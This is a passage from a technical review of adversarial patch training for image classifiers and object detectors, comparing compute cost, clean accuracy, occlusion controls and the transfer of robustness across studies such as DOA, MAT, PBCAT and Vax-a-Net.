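Exhaustive location search takes far more computation than anything Rao and colleagues tried. In the face experiments of Wu and colleagues, Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA) tests a square patch at 961 positions on each image and then makes up to 50 gradient steps. By the same count as before, this takes about 370 times the computation of ordinary training. The gradient-guided search reduces that to about 60 times.

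Wu and colleagues could use exhaustive search because they started from a trained network and ran DOA for only five epochs on 3,178 images. The whole run takes about as much computation as five ordinary epochs on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. On ImageNet, a single epoch of DOA with exhaustive search would take as much computation as 370 ordinary epochs.

A finer search would take even more compute. Kimhi and colleagues used a grid of 12,544 positions per image, and their benchmark has about 19 billion potential placements. Searching that grid during one epoch of ImageNet training would involve about 15 billion placements, and the search would have to start again in the next epoch because the network would have changed.

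Rao and colleagues tested whether location search is worth the extra compute by giving every method 50 forward passes per patch. This allowed 50 colour updates with random placement, 25 with random location optimization, and only 10 with full location optimization. The table shows the robust test error, which is the share of test images the network misclassifies either clean or under attack. The attack is the strongest they used, with full location optimization and 33 restarts. The table also includes two networks from their main experiment, which were trained with 25 updates regardless of compute. Training compute is calculated by counting a backward pass as two forward passes.

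| Placement during training | Colour updates | Forward passes per patch | Cost relative to ordinary training | Robust error, CIFAR-10 | Robust error, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | 25 | 13.5× | 63.3% | 16.4% |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 26× | 35.7% | 20.0% |
| Random location optimization | 25 | 50 | 18× | 62.8% | 10.4% |
| Full location optimization | 10 | 50 | 13× | 56.5% | 23.2% |
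| Full location optimization | 25 | 125 | 30× | 45.1% | 10.6% |

On CIFAR-10, random placement with 50 updates was clearly the best use of 50 forward passes. That budget favours random placement because it excludes backward passes. Random placement made 50 of them and full location optimization made 10, so random placement used about twice as much compute in total. But it also did better than full location optimization with 25 updates, which used slightly more compute, so its advantage doesn't depend on how passes are counted.

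On the traffic signs of GTSRB, random location optimization did best even though it used less compute than random placement with 50 updates. Doubling the number of updates at random positions raised the error from 16.4% to 20.0%. There is no obvious reason why a longer search should make the network less robust, and Rao and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The results don't support a general rule for dividing compute between updates and positions.

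### Training at ImageNet scale

Rao, Metzen and Wu all experimented on small images or small datasets. The clearest example of patch training on all of ImageNet is still Vax-a-Net, by Gittings and colleagues, from 2020. They defended a pre-trained network in two to three hours on one GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, partly because their generator produces patches without a search.

Two to three hours is far too short for hundreds of full passes through 1.2 million images, so the "epochs" in the training schedule must have been much shorter than usual. The low compute use therefore comes from fine-tuning a trained network as well as from the generator. We can't infer from it how much compute it would take to train a robust network from scratch.

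The defended networks also run as fast as the originals, because training changes only the weights. Two older defences that process each image before classification raised the running time of VGG-19 from 0.10 seconds to 0.32 and 1.35 seconds in the same tests. A defence that acts during training requires extra computation only once, which may make it worthwhile for a network that has to classify millions of images.

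Compute alone probably doesn't explain why there are so few experiments at this scale. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust networks with ordinary ones, includes 30 robust ImageNet networks from research on faint perturbations of the whole image. Training against these perturbations also multiplies the number of passes by $K+1$. A patch search at random positions takes no more compute per step, although it may need more steps to find a strong attack.

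### Reusing gradients for object detectors

Object detectors process large images that often contain several objects, so a separate patch search for each object quickly adds a lot of computation. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation required by the earlier methods would grow in proportion to the number of objects. With 25 updates and four trial positions per update, its formula for Rao and colleagues' method gives 125 passes per object, or 625 for an image with five objects.

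This estimate is probably too pessimistic for the colour updates. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel in the image, so the patches on all the objects could be updated from the same pass. Testing positions for several patches at once is harder, because it is unclear which move raised the loss.

PBCAT places a patch at random and uses the gradient to select its vulnerable parts, so it doesn't have to try different positions. It also reduces the computation needed for the updates by using an earlier technique called FreeAT. A backward pass can compute gradients for both the pixels and the weights, but ordinary adversarial training uses only the pixel gradients while searching for an attack. FreeAT uses both, so every backward pass improves the attack and trains the network.

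FreeAT repeats each batch so that the attack can take several steps on the same images, and it makes fewer rounds through the dataset to compensate. PBCAT repeats each batch eight times, so 48 nominal epochs become six rounds through the dataset. The total number of passes through the detector is about the same as in 48 epochs of ordinary training. The disadvantage is that the weights change after every update to the patch, so the attack never finishes optimizing the patch against a fixed network.

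Li and colleagues report in their appendix that, on eight RTX 3090 graphics cards, PBCAT took 44 hours to train the detector Faster R-CNN, 38 for FCOS and 48 for DN-DETR. Adversarial training against faint whole-image perturbations took 34, 26 and 32 hours, so PBCAT took between 29% and 50% longer. They attribute the difference mainly to selecting patch locations, which ran on the CPU and could be made faster. They also describe PBCAT's compute as comparable to that of standard training, but they give no running time for standard training, so that comparison rests on the number of passes.

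Those hours also exclude the training of the backbone, the part of the detector that extracts features. PBCAT starts from a backbone that other researchers had already trained adversarially on ImageNet. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) found in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* that such backbones are essential for robust detectors. No suitable backbone existed for the popular YOLO detectors, and training one was too large a task for the PBCAT experiments. PBCAT therefore takes close to the same compute as ordinary training only when a suitable backbone is available to download.

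### Clean accuracy after patch training

Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, argued that conventional adversarial training is not achievable for patches because there are too many possible positions and producing new patches at every iteration is infeasible. They also argued that patched images differ so much from natural ones that training on them would reduce clean accuracy. They gave no measurements of this loss, and in the same part of the survey they noted that Rao and colleagues improved robustness without losing clean accuracy.

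Patch training mostly did not reduce clean accuracy in Rao and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-10, their normally trained network misclassified 9.7% of clean test images, and their four patch-trained networks misclassified between 8.7% and 10.1%. On GTSRB, the error was 2.7% after normal training and between 2.1% and 2.7% after patch training. Occlusion training with random colours gave errors of 9.1% on CIFAR-10 and 2.0% on GTSRB, so the small improvements don't require optimized patches. They may come from the extra variety in the training images.

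MAT raised clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 55% to 59%, averaged over five training runs, even though the network never trained on clean images. Metzen and colleagues think the patches reduced overfitting. If so, the gain might be smaller for a network that already uses other methods to reduce overfitting.

The effect on clean accuracy depends on the type of patch training, however. Universal adversarial training, which keeps a single patch throughout, lowered clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to 49%. This may be because every training image contained a similar patch, so images without one differed from what the network was trained on.

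On ImageNet, Vax-a-Net raised the clean accuracy of Inception-ResNet-v2 from 78.8% to 80.3%, and Gittings and colleagues report that their other two networks also kept their accuracy. Accuracy on the ten classes targeted by the patches rose much more, from 61.6% to 90.8% for VGG-19. The defence gives extra weight to genuine images of those classes, so the network may have become more willing to predict them. Ten classes out of 1,000 have little effect on overall accuracy. The study had no control network trained for longer without patches, so the improvement in Inception-ResNet-v2 may come from the additional training.

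The results for detectors are less favourable, but the losses are still small. MAT left a traffic-light detector's average precision (a measure of detection quality) unchanged at 0.41 and lowered its recall from 0.47 to 0.45. The detector that Lee and colleagues trained scored somewhat lower on clean images than the original, although half of its training images were clean. PBCAT lowered the average precision of Faster R-CNN from 96.2% to 95.4% on a set of photographs of people but raised it from 86.4% to 92.5% on a set of synthetic scenes. Training against whole-image perturbations alone also reached 92.5% on the synthetic scenes, so that increase can't be attributed to the patches.

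Wu and colleagues found the largest loss of clean accuracy from image-specific patches. Their original network classified 98.69% of 1,148 clean traffic signs correctly, while the DOA networks classified between 92.51% and 97.53%. The worst DOA network made about 70 more mistakes than the original, and its error rate was nearly six times as high. The same method had almost no effect on accuracy for faces, where the original network reached 99.3% and the DOA networks reached between 98.8% and 99.5%.

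### Why the cost varies

Metzen and colleagues also used MAT to train against faint perturbations of the whole image, with the same dataset and architecture. Each colour value could change by at most 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. Clean accuracy fell from 55% to 48%, whereas training against patches had raised it to 59%. The effect on clean accuracy therefore depends heavily on the kind of attack used in training.

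A patch on Tiny ImageNet replaces about 14% of the image and leaves the rest unchanged. The network can still use its ordinary features in the unchanged area if it limits or outweighs what the patch contributes. A faint perturbation changes every region, so to resist it the network has to become less sensitive to small differences everywhere, including those that help tell the classes apart.

Rao and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that patched images differ enough from clean ones for the network to learn about them without changing how it treats clean images. Both explanations are plausible, but neither experiment tests them directly.

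Newer networks trained to resist whole-image perturbations are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks. In *VanillaBench*, the clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks averages 17.9 percentage points below that of the best ordinary network and 9.5 points below that of the median one. The comparison with the median is fairer because the best ordinary network may be much larger than most of the robust ones.

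In Wu and colleagues' experiments, patch-based training (DOA) reduced clean accuracy less than whole-image training did on faces, but more on traffic signs. On faces, training against whole-image perturbations of up to 8 colour steps lowered clean accuracy from 99.3% to 66.5%, while DOA barely changed it. In the matching test on signs, whole-image training lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 95.6%, and DOA to between 92.3% and 94.7%.

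Traffic signs may be a difficult case for patches because some classes, such as 45 mph and 30 mph signs, differ only in their digits. DOA can place its rectangle over those digits, and the network then has to learn the label "45" from an image that no longer shows the number. This could distort what it learns about clean signs. When a rectangle covers the eyes in a face image, more of the identifying evidence remains visible.

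The results for the two search methods fit this explanation, since exhaustive search is more likely to cover the most useful detail. With square patches, networks trained with exhaustive search classified 92.5% to 94.2% of clean signs correctly, compared with 95.5% to 96.5% for gradient-guided search. Rao and colleagues kept patches away from the centre and saw no loss of clean accuracy on their own traffic signs. However, they also included clean images in every batch and trained for many more epochs, so the protected centre may not be the only reason.

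## Three accounts of what the network learns

In most experiments, patch training makes a network more robust without making it noticeably worse on clean images. There are three plausible accounts of how. The network might draw on more of the scene, so that losing any one region matters less. It might limit how much any region can contribute, whatever that region shows. Or it might learn to recognize patterns like the training patches and discount them.

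A prediction survives when the predicted class's lead from the image outside the patch is larger than the most the patch can add for a rival class. The three accounts differ in how training affects this comparison. If the network learns to draw on more of the scene, the lead grows. If it learns a general limit on local influence, the patch can add less whatever it contains, but if it learns to recognize particular patterns, the patch can add less only when its contents are familiar. Researchers who train networks on patches have mostly measured accuracy, and few say which of these changes they think took place.

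### Drawing on more of the scene

A network that identifies dogs mainly by their heads loses most of its evidence when a patch covers the head. Suppose the margins on a clean image total 60, with 40 in the four cells at the dog's head and 20 spread over the other 45. A patch on the head leaves a margin of 20 outside it. If training spreads the same total evenly over all 49 cells, a four-cell patch leaves about 55 wherever it lands. Training with patches in random positions should push the network toward this even spread, and searching for the worst position should push it harder, because the search will often end at the head.

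Explicit statements of this account are rare, and the clearest one concerns ordinary occlusion. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, covered a random square of each training image with a uniform colour. They argued that this encourages the network "to better utilize the full context of the image" instead of relying on a few visual features. As evidence, they compared activations in 18-layer ResNets trained with and without cutout. With cutout, activations were generally stronger in the early layers, and the deeper layers had more activations in the tail of the distribution. They concluded that the network trained with cutout was using a wider variety of features.

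That is weaker evidence than it may seem that the network uses more of the image, because it concerns features rather than where they are. A network could respond to the ear, the eye and the fur on a dog's head, and a single patch could still cover all three.

They also tried covering the areas with the strongest activations, which were often heads, legs or wheels, but this improved accuracy no more than covering random squares. If patches behave similarly, training with them in the worst position may not make the network use much more of the image than training with them in random positions. They found that the best square was 16 by 16 pixels for 10 classes but 8 by 8 for 100, and suggested that context helps less when classes differ only in small details. If so, the rest of the image would help less with traffic signs, where a few digits can determine the class.

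For adversarial patches, the closest claims concern regularization, which reduces overfitting. Rao and colleagues suggested that their patches might have a regularizing effect, and Metzen and colleagues described meta adversarial training (MAT) as an effective regularizer. Cutout is also a regularizer, so one possible explanation for the effect is that the network uses more of the image, but neither group claims this.

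A larger outside margin doesn't necessarily mean that the network uses more of the scene, either. Rao and colleagues' networks, for example, could have increased the margin by relying more on the patch-free centre and less on everything else.

### Limiting what any region can contribute

Successful patches tend to produce extremely large local feature values, as Xiang and colleagues found, so the most direct defence is to stop any location from producing them. Standard CNNs have no built-in ceiling. Most use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, however large they are. But a network can learn a ceiling by combining two ReLU units. For a positive response $a$ and a ceiling $c$,

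$$\min(a, c) = a - \max(a - c,\, 0).$$

The second unit stays at zero until the response passes $c$, then cancels the excess. Convolutional filters apply everywhere in the image, so a ceiling learned from patches at some positions could also work at other positions.

The reasoning behind Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA) depends on protection being at least this general. Wu and colleagues observed that adversarial eyeglass frames and stickers on stop signs look very different but both cover part of the input with adversarial content. The attacker has to avoid suspicion, which limits the size of the covered area but not necessarily its shape or location. They therefore trained networks on rectangles and expected them to resist frames and stickers too. They didn't say what the network would have to learn to do so, and a larger outside margin could also explain such resistance.

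Gittings and colleagues made a stronger claim about Vax-a-Net. They argued that the network had become genuinely robust, rather than learning to ignore particular patches or hide its gradient. A network hides its gradient when effective patches still exist but the gradient no longer helps an attacker find them. That seems unlikely here, because patches optimized on the defended network did more damage than transferred ones, which suggests that its gradients still help an attacker.

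Their case against the idea that the network learns to ignore specific patches is weaker, because the training and test patches shared their target classes. The training curves don't settle the question either. As training went on, the generator's patches became less effective against the original network, and Gittings and colleagues inferred that different patches now fooled the defended one. The classifier could have learned to discount the old patterns, leading the generator to produce new ones. But the same decline could occur under a general limit, because the generator trains only against the current classifier and its patches need not keep fooling the original.

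For comparison, Yu and colleagues built a general limit into the network by hand. Their clipping layer replaces each feature vector $f_{ij}$ with

$$g_{ij} = \frac{f_{ij}}{\lVert f_{ij}\rVert}\,\min\big(\lVert f_{ij}\rVert,\; \alpha\,\overline{\lVert f\rVert}\big),$$

where $\overline{\lVert f\rVert}$ is the mean length of the vectors in the map and $\alpha$ is a constant. The layer keeps the vector's direction and shortens it if it is too long, whether the region shows a patch or a dog's head. Applied to the last feature map, it limits the amount by which one cell can favour rival $r$ over true class $t$:

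$$B \le \alpha\,\overline{\lVert f\rVert}\,\lVert w_r - w_t\rVert .$$

The mean includes the patched cells, so a patch can raise the limit somewhat, but no single cell can exceed it. Patch training adds no layer to enforce such a limit, so the network would have to learn weights that have an equivalent effect.

A network can also discount a region because of its content without having seen any patches. In *Robustness Out of the Box*, Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) tested compositional networks, which replace the final layers of a CNN with a model of how the parts of each object fit together. At each location, the network compares how well the features fit the object with how well they fit a general model of clutter, learned from natural images without the object. If the clutter model fits better, the network leaves that location out of the decision. This mechanism is less general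 than a ceiling because a patch that looks enough like the right part of a rival object could still influence the decision. An ordinary CNN might learn something similar from patch training, which would be hard to distinguish from a ceiling in most tests.

### Discounting familiar patterns

Patches produced by the same search may share features that let a network recognize them, such as textures that are rare in natural images. A few filters that respond to those textures could suppress the patches' effect. The network would then do well on the training patches but would be no harder to fool with a different pattern.

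Metzen and colleagues made this criticism of earlier defences against universal patches, including universal adversarial training, whose single patch changes throughout training. Universal adversarial training protected well against attacks that started from random colours, as its own patch had, but poorly against attacks that started from real images. MAT had a milder form of the same problem when its stored patches started from random colours. That version had 1,000 patches with assigned target classes, so using many patches with different targets doesn't guarantee enough variety.

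Lee and colleagues suggested that the variety of patches might be too small because attackers usually optimize the same objective over a whole dataset. Their patches then converge on similar weaknesses, and a detector trained on them keeps its other weaknesses. Metzen and colleagues saw one case of this convergence when they attacked a traffic-light detector trained with MAT. Patches that started from random colours developed similar red and cyan patterns to patches that started from part of a real image.

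Cosgrove and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the many possible combinations of patch position and texture. They noted that adversarial training assumes a network can become invariant to attacks it has seen, and argued that patches vary too much for this to work well. In principle, texture should be harder than position for a CNN, since a filter that recognizes a pattern in one place can recognize it elsewhere.

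A network can also gain only so much by discounting patterns. Some of the strongest patches that Metzen and colleagues found looked like their target class. For example, one that made a network classify a chimpanzee as an orange resembled an orange. A network that ignored everything orange-like would also misclassify oranges, so the network would need a cue that distinguishes the patch from the fruit, such as exaggerated colours or a sharp square edge. Patch training rarely lowers clean accuracy much, so either the patches contain such cues or the network is doing more than discounting patterns.

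### What each account predicts

Neither accuracy under the training attack nor the size of the vulnerable area is enough to tell the accounts apart. Rao and colleagues concluded from maps of successful patch positions that training reduces the area of the image that is vulnerable to patches. In the dog example, suppose a patch can add 40 for a rival class. It succeeds on the head, where it leaves an outside margin of 20, and fails almost everywhere else. Training could protect the head either by spreading the evidence evenly, which would raise the outside margin to 55, or by reducing the patch's contribution from 40 to 15. That reduction could apply to all patches or only to the kind used to draw the map.

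The accounts differ more clearly on four other tests. The table shows what each predicts if it is the whole explanation.

| Test | Draws on more of the scene | Limits every region | Discounts familiar patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary occlusion training | Gives much of the protection | Gives little protection | Gives little protection |
| Unfamiliar patches of the same size | Protection carries over | Protection carries over | Protection largely disappears |
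| Attribution on clean images | Evidence spreads to more regions | Only the highest peaks shrink, if anything | Little change |
| Stronger attacks | Accuracy falls as the search finds larger contributions | Accuracy levels off once patches reach the limit | Accuracy falls as the search finds new patterns |

Occlusion training removes evidence, like patch training, so it should also teach the network to use the rest of the image. But random colours don't look much like optimized patches, and they rarely produce large feature values for a wrong class, so the network has little reason to learn a limit. Occlusion training may also raise the outside margin, but not by enough to outweigh an optimized patch. If it fails to protect a network, that would therefore show that wider use of the scene isn't sufficient, but patch training might still produce it.

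Tests with unfamiliar patches should keep the number of affected cells the same. Cosgrove and colleagues divided a fixed patch area among up to eight patches, which also changes how many cells the attack reaches. If each patch affects the cells it covers and their immediate neighbours, one patch covering a 2-by-2 block affects 16 cells, while four separate one-cell patches can affect 36. All three accounts predict that the four patches will do more damage, so a larger drop in accuracy is weak evidence of whether the network had learned specific patterns.

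A ceiling on local contributions can be hard to identify from attribution maps of clean images. A low enough ceiling reduces the strongest contributions in these images, such as those from the dog's head. But many attribution maps are rescaled so that the highest value is always the same, which makes a lower peak look like more evidence from everywhere else. A ceiling above the usual range for clean images wouldn't show up at all.

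Stronger attacks use more steps or more starting points to find a better patch. Accuracy eventually levels off under any attack because a patch has a limited number of pixels, so the useful comparison is how early this happens and at what accuracy. If the network has learned a low general limit, accuracy should level off early, and the starting pattern should make little difference. A network that only discounts familiar patterns might look just as stable until an attack starts from a pattern unlike the training patches.

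### How the accounts can combine

A network can make all three changes at once, so it helps to measure how much each contributes. Suppose that before training the outside margin is 45 and a patch can add 60, so the attack succeeds. After training, with the overall scale of the scores unchanged, the outside margin is 54, unfamiliar patches can add 48, and familiar ones can add 32. The prediction now survives a familiar patch by 22, whereas before training it failed by 15. The improvement is 37, of which 9 comes from the larger outside margin, 12 from the general limit on what any patch can add, and 16 from discounting familiar patterns.

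Gains in accuracy are harder to attribute to separate changes. The prediction also stays correct with an unfamiliar patch, by 54 to 48, but only because two changes occurred together. With the larger outside margin alone, the patch would have outweighed the evidence for the correct class by 60 to 54, and with the general limit alone, by 48 to 45. An experiment that isolates either change could find almost no improvement in accuracy even if both are necessary.

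## What occlusion and fixed-position training show

A patch hides part of the image and adds content that favours a wrong class. Occlusion training with random colours only hides regions, so comparing it with patch training helps show how much the added content matters. A second control trains the network on optimized patches that always sit in the same place, since it could then learn to discount that place instead of the patch. Rao and colleagues ran both controls in 2020, using the same small ResNet-20 as for their other networks.

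### Practice with hidden regions

The table shows the robust test error of four networks from Rao and colleagues under two attacks. One attack always puts its patch near the top left corner, and the other puts it at random places outside the protected centre. Each attack makes 33 attempts on each image, and the image counts as an error if any attempt succeeds.

| Patches in training | CIFAR-10, corner attack | CIFAR-10, random-place attack | GTSRB, corner attack | GTSRB, random-place attack |
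|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100.0% | 12.5% | 95.4% |
| Random colours, random places | 94.5% | 99.7% | 6.7% | 69.2% |
| Optimized, always in the corner | 63.4% | 82.1% | 3.0% | 85.6% |
| Optimized, random places | 51.0% | 60.9% | 3.4% | 11.3% |

On CIFAR-10, occlusion training gave almost no protection against randomly placed patches. Training with optimized patches over the same range of positions lowered the error to 60.9%, so the content of the training patches made a difference of about 39 percentage points. On GTSRB traffic signs, however, occlusion training lowered the error from 95.4% to 69.2%, just under a third of the reduction that optimized patches achieved.

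*Meta Adversarial Training* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021), an earlier version of the paper that introduced MAT, included two similar controls on Tiny ImageNet. One filled the training patches with uniform noise, and the other used CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another. Both raised clean accuracy from 55% to 57%, but under the strongest universal attack both networks' accuracy fell to 2%, the same as after standard training, compared with 53% after MAT. These are averages over five training runs, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

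CutMix is an interesting control because the piece it pastes into an image contains real evidence for another class. But its original form also mixes the two labels in proportion to their areas, which rewards the network for counting the pasted piece as evidence. If Metzen and colleagues kept that rule, their CutMix training did not teach the network to discount a foreign region. In one of their examples, the strongest smooth patches made both the standard network and the CutMix network classify a chimpanzee as a police van.

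The Tiny ImageNet results are less informative about the value of optimized content than Rao and colleagues' results, because most of the adversarial methods failed there too. The best of these, universal adversarial training, reached only 9% accuracy under the strongest attack.

### Coping with a hole but not with a patch

Occlusion training might have failed in these tests because it didn't teach the networks to cope with missing regions. Neither group reports how its networks performed when part of the image was blank. In other studies, though, such training usually does help networks cope with missing regions. *CutMix* (2019) found that both CutMix and cutout made ResNet-50 significantly more accurate on occluded ImageNet images. *AGVBench* (2026), a benchmark for recognizing people by their veins, covered up to half of each image with random squares. The accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet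 stayed stable after training with cutout or CutMix but fell quickly after most other kinds of augmentation.

A network can become more accurate on occluded images without depending less on any one region. *MergeMix* (2025) tested a transformer, a different architecture from a CNN, on ImageNet images with increasing amounts of occlusion. The version trained with CutMix was more accurate throughout. With half of the image hidden, it classified 72.9% correctly, compared with 67.9% after ordinary training. But CutMix had also raised accuracy on complete images from 75.5% to 80.2%, so both versions lost a little over seven points to the occlusion, and the CutMix version was hardly more tolerant of missing regions.

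*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test. Saxena, Verma and colleagues trained a five-layer CNN and a ResNet-50 on GTSRB images, placing two square masks on every training image, more often near the centre. Each mask hid about 8% of the image. They also trained the same networks without masks for comparison, then attacked all four with patches covering 2.4% of the image, optimized for 100 steps at one random place per image.

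Mask training clearly taught the networks to classify signs with regions hidden. When Saxena and colleagues masked a single region near the centre, the normally trained CNN misclassified between 50% and 59% of the signs, because speed-limit signs look alike once their digits are hidden. Mask training removed this weakness. In a stricter test, they measured the share of images that a network classified correctly under all 666 combinations of one or two masks. Mask training raised that share from 1.7% to 53.5% for the CNN and from 4.8% to 60.0% for ResNet-50.

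The same training had little consistent effect against optimized patches. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 70.0% for the CNN and rose from 76.6% to 80.7% for ResNet-50. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance. Their attack was also much weaker than Rao and colleagues', which used 33 attempts per image. A stronger attack would probably have lowered all four figures, but it seems unlikely to reveal a large benefit that the weaker one missed.

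Mask training becomes much more useful when the defence also covers the patch at test time. *PatchCleanser* (2021) classifies many copies of an image, each with a different part masked, so that wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. In that copy the patch has no effect, and the network only has to recognize an image with part of it missing. With this defence added, mask training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on Saxena and colleagues' patched signs from 74.6% to 85.7%. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, uses cutout training for the same reason, to make the network more tolerant of the masks.

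In the survival condition, occlusion training raises the margin outside the patch, and the test-time mask reduces the patch's contribution to zero. Without the mask, an attacker can still make the patch's contribution outweigh the larger margin.

A similar result for object detectors is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues trained a YOLOv5 detector with several kinds of augmentation, including one that replaced parts of the image with noise. Patches optimized against this detector made it miss 59.3% of objects, compared with 60.0% for a detector without the augmentation. Training the detector on a fixed set of optimized patches instead reduced the share of objects it missed under random noise from 52.5% to 17.8%, but newly optimized patches still caused almost as many misses as before. Most of the damage may have come from hiding the scene, since the patches covered more than a quarter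 of the image and the original detector missed only about ten percentage points more objects with optimized patches than with noise. If so, the results are only weak evidence that a detector can learn to tolerate occlusion without learning to resist a patch's content.

### What the occlusion results rule out

On CIFAR-10, training with hidden regions wasn't enough to stop a patch from dominating the prediction, which counts against wider use of the scene as the whole explanation of how patch training works. Patch training may still widen the network's use of the scene, because an optimized patch also hides part of the image and may push the network to spread its evidence much further than a random patch does. Suppose the cells outside a patch have a total margin of 45 for the true class. If a patch of random colours adds nothing for a rival class, the prediction is safe and the training loss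 is already low, so a larger margin would reduce the loss very little. If an optimized patch adds 60 for a rival, the loss stays high until the network raises the outside margin above 60 or lowers what the patch can add. Results from occlusion training don't show which of these happens.

Occlusion training may have raised the margin somewhat on CIFAR-10, since an attack with only 10 updates fooled the occlusion-trained network much less often than the undefended one. If so, the increase was too small to protect the network from a thorough attack.

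The partial benefit on GTSRB is consistent with this, but the network could have relied more on the patch-free centre, where a sign's digits or symbol usually are, rather than using more of the scene. In Saxena and colleagues' experiments, both the training masks and the patches could cover the centre, and the benefit was small or absent. The two studies differ in too many other ways, including patch size and attack strength, for this comparison to show which explanation is right.

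The compositional networks of Cosgrove and colleagues were designed for ordinary occlusion but resist patches without any patch training, which might seem to contradict the occlusion results. On PASCAL3D+, a set of object photographs, an attack with one patch covering up to 10% of the image succeeded on 18.0% of the images that the compositional network had classified correctly, compared with 99.6% for an ordinary VGG16. On GTSRB, with patches covering up to 1%, the attack succeeded on 43.9% for the compositional network and 92.6% for VGG16. However, the compositional network classified only 61.7% of clean signs correctly, compared with 95.2% for VGG16.

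But these networks also leave out locations that look like clutter, which limits what a patch can add. Their success supports the view that robustness to patches requires a way to discount the patched region. The attack used the networks' outputs but not their gradients, so an attacker with full access might do better.

### Optimized patches in one place

Training a network on optimized patches in the corner, then testing it with patches elsewhere, helps show whether it learned to resist patches or only to discount the corner. If it learned only to discount the corner, it should be about as vulnerable elsewhere as an undefended network. A ResNet can't give the corner less weight at the final pooling step, because average pooling weights every location equally. Its earlier layers could still detect the corner, though, because CNNs usually pad the image with zeros and filters near the edge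 respond to them.

On CIFAR-10, training with patches in one corner also gave some protection against patches elsewhere. When the attack placed patches at random locations, the corner-trained network had an error of 82.1%, compared with 100.0% for the undefended network and 60.9% for the network trained with patches at random locations. The corner-trained network must have learned something that didn't depend on the corner, either about the patches themselves or about using the rest of the image.

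The corner-trained network's error was 18.7 points higher under the random-place attack than under the corner attack, but only part of that gap shows that its protection was tied to the corner. The random-place attack draws a new position for each of its 33 attempts, so it also searches for weak places, while the corner attack tries only one. The network trained at random places had training that did not favour the corner, and its error still rose by 9.9 points. About half of the corner-trained network's gap may therefore come from the attack's wider choice of positions.

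More surprisingly, training with patches at random places protected the corner better than training with patches in the corner. With 25 updates per training patch, the error under the corner attack was 51.0% after random-place training and 63.4% after corner training. With 50 updates, the errors were 13.2% and 45.3%, respectively. Yet random placement put a patch in exactly that corner position in only about one of every 336 patched images.

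One plausible explanation is that the corner-trained network learned a narrow response, which handles corner patches from a short search but fails against those from a longer one. Random placement makes such a response less useful, because the patch lands on different parts of the object and at different distances from the edge. Under a much shorter corner attack, the two networks with 25 updates did equally well, as expected if this explanation is correct.

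On GTSRB, training with patches in the corner hardly helped against patches placed elsewhere. Error under the random-place attack was 85.6%, compared with 69.2% after occlusion training. Rao and colleagues took this as a sign that the location of training patches might matter more for robustness than their content.

A simpler reason may be that corner patches did little harm on GTSRB even without a defence. The strongest corner attack raised the undefended network's error only to 12.5%, from 2.7% on clean images. The corner of a sign photograph probably shows mostly background or the sign's rim, and a patch there rarely changes the prediction. The training patches therefore caused little loss, and the network had little to learn from them. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, corner patches fooled the undefended network on almost every image. Doubling the number of updates on GTSRB while keeping the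 patch in the corner lowered the error under the random-place attack only from 85.6% to 84.0%. Training with random colours at random places at least gave the network practice at classifying signs with parts covered.

Li and colleagues found a related effect when they trained object detectors with PBCAT. They divided each training patch into small squares and kept half of them. Against a patch attack on images of people, the detector's average precision was 77.6% when they kept the squares with the largest gradients and 59.0% when they chose the squares at random. As on GTSRB, training with optimized content helped less when the content was in places that had little influence on the prediction.

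Whether location or content made the larger difference depended on the dataset. On GTSRB, moving the patches from the corner to random places lowered the error by 74 points, while changing from random colours to optimized ones lowered it by 58. On CIFAR-10, the change in location lowered it by 21 points and the change in content by 39. Rao and colleagues didn't train a network on random colours in the corner, so we can't work out how much each factor contributes without the other. On both datasets, the network trained with optimized patches at varied places was far more robust to randomly placed patches than either control.

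## Whether protection carries over to unfamiliar patches

In the comparisons by Rao and colleagues, the test patches had the same size and shape as the training patches and came from the same kind of search, so a network could have done just as well by learning only to discount the patterns this search produces. Changing the texture, shape or size of the test patches helps show whether the network learned something more general.

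### Changing the texture

Metzen and colleagues came closest to changing the texture alone. Their attacks on Tiny ImageNet all used universal patches of the same size and in the same range of positions as the training patches, and each search took 2,500 gradient steps. The attacks differed in where the search started or what patterns it allowed:

- The noise-start attack begins with random colours.
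- The image-start attack begins with a real image, shrunk to the size of the patch.
- The smooth attack removes fine detail. It converts the patch into spatial frequencies, deletes the high ones and converts the rest back, which leaves only gradual changes in colour.
- The earlier-patch attack begins with the most damaging patch that attacks found at earlier stages of the network's training.

The table shows the accuracy of four kinds of network, averaged over five training runs. The last two rows show two versions of meta adversarial training (MAT) that differ only in how they initialize their 1,000 stored patches.

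| Training | Noise start | Image start | Smooth | Earlier patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3% | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| Universal adversarial training | 41% | 9% | 15% | 12% |
| MAT, stored patches began as noise | 56% | 32% | 26% | 52% |
| MAT, stored patches began as images | 56% | 55% | 53% | 55% |

Universal adversarial training loses most of its protection when the attacker starts from a photograph instead of noise, which is consistent with the idea that networks only discount familiar patterns. MAT with noise-started patches has a milder form of the same weakness, and its accuracy falls from 56% to 26% against smooth patches.

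However, a search that starts from noise can still end at any smooth patch, so a perfect search would do at least as much damage without the filter. The noise-start search must therefore have got stuck at 41%, since much more damaging patches existed. The earlier-patch attack supports this, because it lowered the same network's accuracy to 12% by continuing from patches that had worked earlier in training. The protection from universal adversarial training is therefore narrow, whether the training taught the network to discount noise-like patterns or only made harmful patches hard to reach from noise.

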